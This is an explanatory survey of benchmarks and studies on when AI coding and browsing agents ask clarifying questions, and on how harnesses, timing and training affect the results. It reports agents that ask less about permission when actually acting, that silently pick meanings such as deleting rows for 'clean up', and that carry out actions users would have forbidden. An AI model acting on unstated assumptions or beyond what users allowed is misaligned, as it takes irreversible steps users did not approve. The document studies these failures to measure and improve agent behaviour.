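Varying an agent's instructions while keeping the model the same can show how much of the problem is a tendency not to ask. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks. These agents combine a model with a harness, the program that gives it tools and instructions. With the default settings, OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of the tasks using GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code solved 3% using Claude Opus 4.7. Some harnesses discouraged questions once the agent had started writing code, which partly explains these low results.

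The researchers then added detailed instructions on when and how to ask, and a new tool for asking. Codex now solved 53% of the tasks, but Claude Code solved only 15%. Codex responded most to being told that it must ask or it would fail, which raised its average from 0.5 questions to 4.7. Claude Code benefited more when the researchers removed its permission to infer missing information from existing code, apparently because it had treated patterns in the code as sufficient answers.

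Trinh and colleagues say the problem is knowing when to ask, rather than asking well. Codex's improvement shows that the model already knew enough to find many of the gaps. But it may not have noticed them under the default settings, since an instruction to ask can also make an agent search more carefully. Even under the best settings, both agents performed much worse than they did with full information.

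*AM-Bench* also found that, across five models and four harnesses, the rate of clarification requests varied more between harnesses than between models. A difference in how often two commercial agents ask for clarification may therefore be due more to their default instructions than to what their models know.

How often models ask also depends on whether they are judging an action or carrying it out. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios with a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and let them choose between acting, asking for permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing. The models then carried out the same scenarios as tasks, using tools. All ten asked less often when they had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking, for example, fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

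It looks as if the models noticed a reason to ask and proceeded anyway, but the two tests differed in more than one way. The models saw the proposed action only when judging, and the instructions for the tool tasks never mentioned permission. A model may overlook a reason to ask when nobody draws its attention to it. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules about when to ask, they made the right decision in at least 97% of cases, so they could follow a clear rule. However, most of the scenarios concern permission, and an agent can usually tell that it lacks permission more easily than it can identify which fact is missing.

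### Too many questions and too few

Unlike HiL-Bench, some benchmarks include gaps that an agent can fill by itself. For *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, then ran agents on the altered tasks to see how much the missing information mattered. They call a gap outcome-critical if the agents always failed without the information, benign if they always succeeded, and divergent if the results varied. The finished benchmark has 285 tasks of all three kinds.

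| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use tasks: trials with a question | 97% | 73% | 63% | 50% |
| Tool-use tasks: solved without and with asking | 42% → 74% | 39% → 71% | 46% → 72% | 44% → 65% |
| Office tasks: trials with a question | 87% | 79% | 18% | 32% |
| Software tasks: trials with a question | 81% | 11% | 12% | 0% |
| Software tasks: solved without and with asking | 69% → 91% | 79% → 79% | 69% → 73% | 73% → 72% |

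Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too many questions and the Gemini models too few. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 improved about as much as Sonnet 4.5 overall, but less than half as much per question. On the software tasks, its questions helped, and it solved more tasks than any other model. Whether it asked too many therefore depends on how much interruptions burden the user, which the researchers did not quantify.

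In the software results, Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and still solved 79% of the tasks, perhaps because it could infer much of what was missing. This fits the view that knowledge leads models to assume rather than ask, though many of the assumptions here were right. HiL-Bench leaves out cases like these, where a model can succeed by inferring the missing information.

The wording of a request may also affect whether an agent notices a gap. Pu and colleagues replaced some details with vague phrases such as "the file" instead of deleting them. These vague requests could be particularly difficult because they often led agents to make confident assumptions, while a deletion could make the gap more obvious.

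Sonnet 4.5 also asked more often when the user was available. Over 300 trials, it asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to answer, but only 124 when told that the user was busy and shouldn't be disturbed. It also took account of how much the gap mattered. It used the question tool 0.99 times per trial when the user was waiting and the gap was outcome-critical, compared with 0.22 times when the user was busy and the gap was benign. The model must therefore have been able to tell, at least roughly, which gaps mattered. In other conditions, it may sometimes have stayed silent because it judged that a question wasn't worth the interruption.

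### Training agents when to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to find gaps. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had asked about. The agent that found four of five gaps with 50 questions would earn 1.2 points for the relevant questions and 0.8 for the share of gaps it found, but it would lose 4.6 for the other questions. Its total would be −2.6, compared with zero for an agent that asked nothing.

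The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved. Each version also asked better questions about the kind of task it wasn't trained on, although these gains were smaller. Facts about databases are unlikely to explain why a model improves on software, so this result supports the view that asking well is a separate skill from knowing the subject.

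However, the model may have learned to expect gaps rather than to judge when to ask, because every task in HiL-Bench contains several. Testing whether it can also tell when nothing is missing requires complete requests. Huang and colleagues tested their training method, CLEAT, on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. The trained agent asked questions in 85.6% of the vague cases and made the right decision about whether to ask in 84.0% of all cases. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how often they made the right decision, so the asking rate alone is a poor measure of judgment.

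### Developers' rules and agents in use

The right amount of asking also depends on what developers want. In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a related guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions "when appropriate". Neither rule sets a threshold, so the model has to decide when to ask.

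The guideline also allows an agent to state its assumption, which many benchmarks count as a failure. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents with ambiguous instructions, classifies "I will assume the data is sorted" as bypassing clarification. A user who reads that sentence can correct the assumption, at least before the agent does anything irreversible. The most common failure in ClarEval's single-turn tests was worse for the user because the agent silently picked a likely meaning, for example by always interpreting "clean up" as an instruction to delete incomplete rows from a table. Other agents recognized that something was wrong but asked only "Can you provide more details?", which didn't tell the user what was missing.

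In Anthropic's data on ordinary use of Claude Code, both Claude's questions and users' interruptions became more common as tasks became more complex, but the questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it, CFA UK reports. The data cover 500,000 interactive sessions, according to MarketNews, which reposted the study's figure captions.

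We would expect this from an agent that notices more gaps when there are more to notice. But the study counts the questions Claude asked, so it doesn't measure the gaps Claude overlooked. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague request, compared with 35% to offer a choice between approaches and 21% to collect diagnostic information.

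## Does asking lead to better action?

A clarifying question improves the result only if it targets something the user left unstated, the user can answer it, the answer arrives in time, and the agent acts on it. An agent can do well at one of these steps and fail at the next. In Battleship, for example, weaker models barely scored better when a program chose much more informative questions for them, because they couldn't turn the answers into good shots.

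Li and colleagues give an example of a clarifying question that fails to get the missing information. A user with a table of a company's tax assets for 2018 and 2019 asked for the operating loss carryforward but didn't name a year. One model asked "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated that they were asking about the operating loss carryforward, and the model gave a wrong total. A model trained with the researchers' method asked "Which period are you asking about?", learned that it was 2019, and answered correctly.

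### Questions that miss what the user left out

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed users' requirements from the request to the finished task. Its agents used a web browser to carry out 74 tasks. In the 38 information tasks, they gathered and compared facts on live websites. In the 36 action tasks, they used copies of real sites to do things such as order food or book a stay.

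For each task, a simulated user received the original instruction and a profile of 37 attributes, such as age, income and patience, and wrote a request in that person's own words. The four users for each task were an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a busy person with a deadline. The agent saw only the conversation and could ask up to five questions. In a fifth run, the agent received the original instruction word for word, as a full-information condition.

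Across nine models and 3,330 runs, average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the users' own requests. It fell least with experts' requests (to 50.4%) and most with older adults' requests (to 40.2%).

Few agents asked for the missing details. Users left out the most detail on information tasks, but only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of those runs. On action tasks, the same two models asked in about half of the runs. Agents mostly asked for confirmation on these tasks. They asked in 78% of the runs where the user wanted to review something first, but in only 16% of the runs where the user simply told them to act.

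Of the 609 questions that the nine models asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about none of the requirements. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably useful confirmations. The percentages are rough because a language model decided which requirements each user had raised, and one of the two people who checked its decisions agreed with it only slightly more than chance would predict.

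The models that asked the most questions were not the best at targeting omitted requirements. GPT-6 Astra asked 158 questions, but only 15% targeted an omission, compared with 42% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 65 questions. The two models asked about omissions roughly equally often (about 24 and 27 times), although Astra costs more than 30 times as much per token. They also completed about the same number of the original tasks, so task ability alone doesn't explain the difference in how well they targeted their questions.

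### After a well-aimed question

Li and colleagues report 53 cases in which an agent asked about an omitted requirement. On action tasks, the agent then met the requirement in 14 of 20 cases. On information tasks, it did so in only 10 of 33 (30%), while agents met the same requirements 61% of the time when the original instruction stated them. With 33 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 47%, but even 47% is well below 61%, so asking for a detail on these tasks worked less well than having it from the start.

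The answers were part of the problem. The simulated user could consult the original instruction, but 78% of its answers added details that the task didn't contain, and 9% contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer averaged 14% completion, compared with 29% for other runs in which the agent asked a question. In one case, the agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. The simulated user said 2025 or 2026 in all four runs, but the site had data only for 2024, and every run failed. The agent that received the original instruction asked nothing and passed.

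Real users might invent fewer details, but they can't always answer. In the software experiments in *Asking What Matters*, the share of answerable questions fell as the number of questions rose. The researchers argue that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the programming agent's instructions. As evidence, they cite a model trained without a reward for answerable questions, which hardly helped the agent. But clutter alone can't explain this result, because that model asked only about 1.6 questions per problem without learning anything new from them, while GPT-5 asked about 3.2 such questions and helped far more.

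Agents also mishandled information they already had. In 1,230 runs, the agent did worse with a user's own request than with the original instruction. In 59.9% of these, it acted on what the user had asked for but got at least one requirement wrong. In another 17.1%, it lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. Li and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is keeping to what the user said over a long series of actions.

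These figures probably understate what better questions could do. On information tasks, 46% of the runs that did worse missed at least one requirement the user had never mentioned, often along with other requirements. A requirement also counted as taken up even if the agent misread it, and a question might have prevented the misreading.

### Comparing runs with and without questions

Li and colleagues compared runs with a question to runs without one within each task. Runs with a question did better for four models and worse for five. The differences ranged from 16 points better for Kimi K3 to 50 points worse for Grok 4.6, though the Grok comparison covers only five tasks.

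Comparing success rates between runs with and without questions can mislead because agents ask more often when the work is hard. Suppose an agent solves 80% of easy requests without asking, and asking raises its success on hard requests from 20% to 40%. If it asks only about the hard requests, it will succeed in 40% of runs with a question and 80% of runs without, even though asking doubled its success on the hard ones.

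The agents in *PersonaCUABench* behaved somewhat like this. On information tasks, they asked in 7.5% of runs where the original instruction had also led to failure and in 2.9% where it hadn't. On action tasks, they asked in 31% and 26%. Comparing runs of the same task removes differences between tasks, but not between users. For example, an older adult's vague request may prompt a question and also make the task harder to complete.

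The researchers therefore gave GPT-6 Astra all the opening requests again, but required it to ask at least one question before acting.

| Average task completion, GPT-6 Astra | Free to ask | Required to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Information tasks, original instruction | 76.2% | 77.6% |
| Information tasks, users' own requests | 58.2% | 54.9% |
| Action tasks, original instruction | 58.3% | 47.2% |
| Action tasks, users' own requests | 27.8% | 28.5% |

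With the users' own requests, the share of runs containing a question rose from 38% to 100%, but overall completion fell from 43.4% to 42.1%, which could be due to chance. With the original instructions for action tasks, five runs changed from success to failure and only one from failure to success. In those five, the simulated user added a constraint that wasn't in the instruction, such as wanting a message before the agent hired someone, and the agent obeyed and never completed the task.

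This experiment shows that forcing a model to ask questions isn't enough, but it provides little evidence about the value of good questions. On information tasks, users had mentioned 75.7% of the requirements by the end of the original conversations and 74.0% by the end of the forced ones. The extra questions didn't bring out the missing requirements, so the agent had nothing new to act on.

In a separate run, Astra had access to the user's profile. Completion fell by 2.7 points on information tasks and rose by 2.8 on action tasks, though the rise could be due to chance. Experts got longer answers and were more satisfied with them. But a profile describes the kind of person asking, so an agent can't tell from it which requirements that person has left out.

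### When the answer arrives

An answer can also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed the agents' ability to ask, so that they could study timing separately from skill at asking. They used 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW, covering tool use, office work and software. They measured how many actions each model needed with full information, then supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

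They expected the value of an answer to depend on how much of the work already rested on a guess:

V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t))

Here V(t) is the value of the answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. If half an agent's actions have assumed the wrong file format, learning the right one can provide at most half its original benefit. The formula assumes the agent can't undo those actions. The researchers predicted that answers about the goal would lose their value fastest, because the goal affects almost everything an agent does, and that answers about inputs, such as which file to use, would lose it more gradually.

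The table shows how often a model solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing information | Full information | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use: inputs | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Software: goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Software: inputs | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
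| Software: constraints | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start. After 30%, the benefit had shrunk from 38 points to 10, and after 70% it was gone. Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway through the work. But on these tasks, the benefit of those answers fell from 13 points to 3 by the 30% mark, and 3 points is about one case out of 28. So there is only weak evidence that information about goals and information about inputs lose value at different rates.

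According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The software results contradict this, since agents did much better with an answer at the 90% point than with none, for all three kinds of information in the table. One reason may be that an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can repeat other kinds of work. Another may be that some software tasks took only one action, so the "late" answers came at the same time as the early ones. The groups are also small (18 to 31 combinations of task and model), and several did better with a later answer than with full information, which is probably noise.

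In a further 300 sessions on office tasks, the prompt warned the agents that information might be missing and told them to ask for it, but they decided for themselves when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now well behind the best.

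Judging by the tool-use results, most of these questions came too late to help with an unclear goal. On the office tasks, however, timing hardly mattered. When the goal was unclear, models solved 8% to 12% of the tasks regardless of when they got the answer, and 12% when they got no answer. Even with full information, they solved only 20%. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although Sonnet 4.5 asked less often and later. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to their questions.

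An agent can't always ask within the first tenth of a task, because many gaps appear only once it has started working, as in HiL-Bench. World knowledge could help with the gaps an agent can anticipate. For example, an agent that knows about spreadsheets can ask about the file format before it starts.

### The software around the model

Whether an agent asks a question at all also depends on its harness. *AM-Bench* measured this with 48 tasks. Each task had one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. *AM-Bench* ran five models in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

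On the incomplete tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for clarification in 47.3% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and 3.0% with another called OpenClaw, although the model's knowledge was the same in both. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern, asking in 10.5% of runs with NullClaw and 19.4% with OpenClaw, so changing the harness doesn't move every model's rate in the same direction. Averaged over the five models, the rate was 26.6% with NullClaw and between 8.5% and 10.7% with the other harnesses. The benchmark's finding that harnesses matter more than models for the asking rate depends on including NullClaw, because without it the rate varied more between models than between harnesses.

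Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. The researchers instead estimated what answers would have achieved:

Estimated success = (1 − C) · J + C · F

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the fraction of attempts in which the same model and harness solved the complete version of the task. A run without a question is scored by its actual result. If an agent asked and then failed, but solved the complete version in two of three attempts, the run counts as two-thirds of a success.

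When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and the estimate raised success from 12.5% to 36.6%. When constraints were missing, they asked in only 4.9% of runs, and success rose from zero to 3.2%. In those runs, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but nearly always did something the user would have forbidden. They had little reason to suspect that these actions were forbidden. In a scheduling task, for example, the version without the constraint invited the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, but the complete version prohibited using that material.

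The estimate assumes that the user supplies everything the agent needs and that the agent then works as well as it would have with a complete request. The 10 of 33 cases in *PersonaCUABench* suggest that this assumption is too optimistic, at least for information tasks.

### What question scores and outcome scores miss

A benchmark that scored only the accuracy of questions could rank the agent that completes the fewest tasks first. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 211 search tasks, each with one to three ambiguous points. Qwen3.6-Max had the highest share of accurate questions (94.7%), but it asked only about 15 questions in the whole test and got the fewest tasks right (12.3%). Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's questions were about as accurate (93.8%), but it asked 12 times as many and got 43.1% of the tasks right, more than any other model.

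A model's questions can score well on average but still give an agent less help overall. An early version of the trained model in *Asking What Matters* asked questions that were slightly more answerable than GPT-5's and equally relevant. But it asked less than a third as many (1.5 per problem), and the programming agent solved 24.2% of the problems with its help, far fewer than with GPT-5's.

In Tao and colleagues' tests, agents got past 93.4% of the ambiguous points when they searched and then asked, and 56.5% when they guessed directly. This is weaker evidence for asking than the gap suggests, because the agents chose when to ask and the researchers had made sure that one clue from the simulated user could resolve each ambiguity. Reminding the models that requests might be ambiguous raised average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions after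 the reminder, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%.

Scoring only outcomes hides lucky guesses. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents that also receive first-person images, includes 28 tasks in which the agent may need to ask which item the user means. One model, Terra, chose the right item in 23 of them. The researchers reviewed those runs and found that in 20, the request could still have meant at least two items when Terra chose. If two items had been equally likely each time, guessing would have been right about half the time. Terra's default choices probably matched what the benchmark's designers had in mind, and might match what real users mean less well.

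An outcome score can also penalize an agent for doing what the user wanted. In 11.2% of the *PersonaCUABench* runs that did worse with a user's own request, the agent had stopped because the user asked for a draft or a review, and the checker counted the task as failed. When outcomes are measured after a rejected plan, as in Ask2Decide, the score can instead be too generous, because an agent that asked nothing can use the correction to recover.

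An outcome score can reverse the ranking of agents if nobody answers their questions. In *AM-Bench*, agents using the Codex harness solved 22.2% of the incomplete tasks, and those using NullClaw solved 19.9%. Including the estimated benefit of answers put NullClaw's agents ahead, 36.0% to 29.6%.
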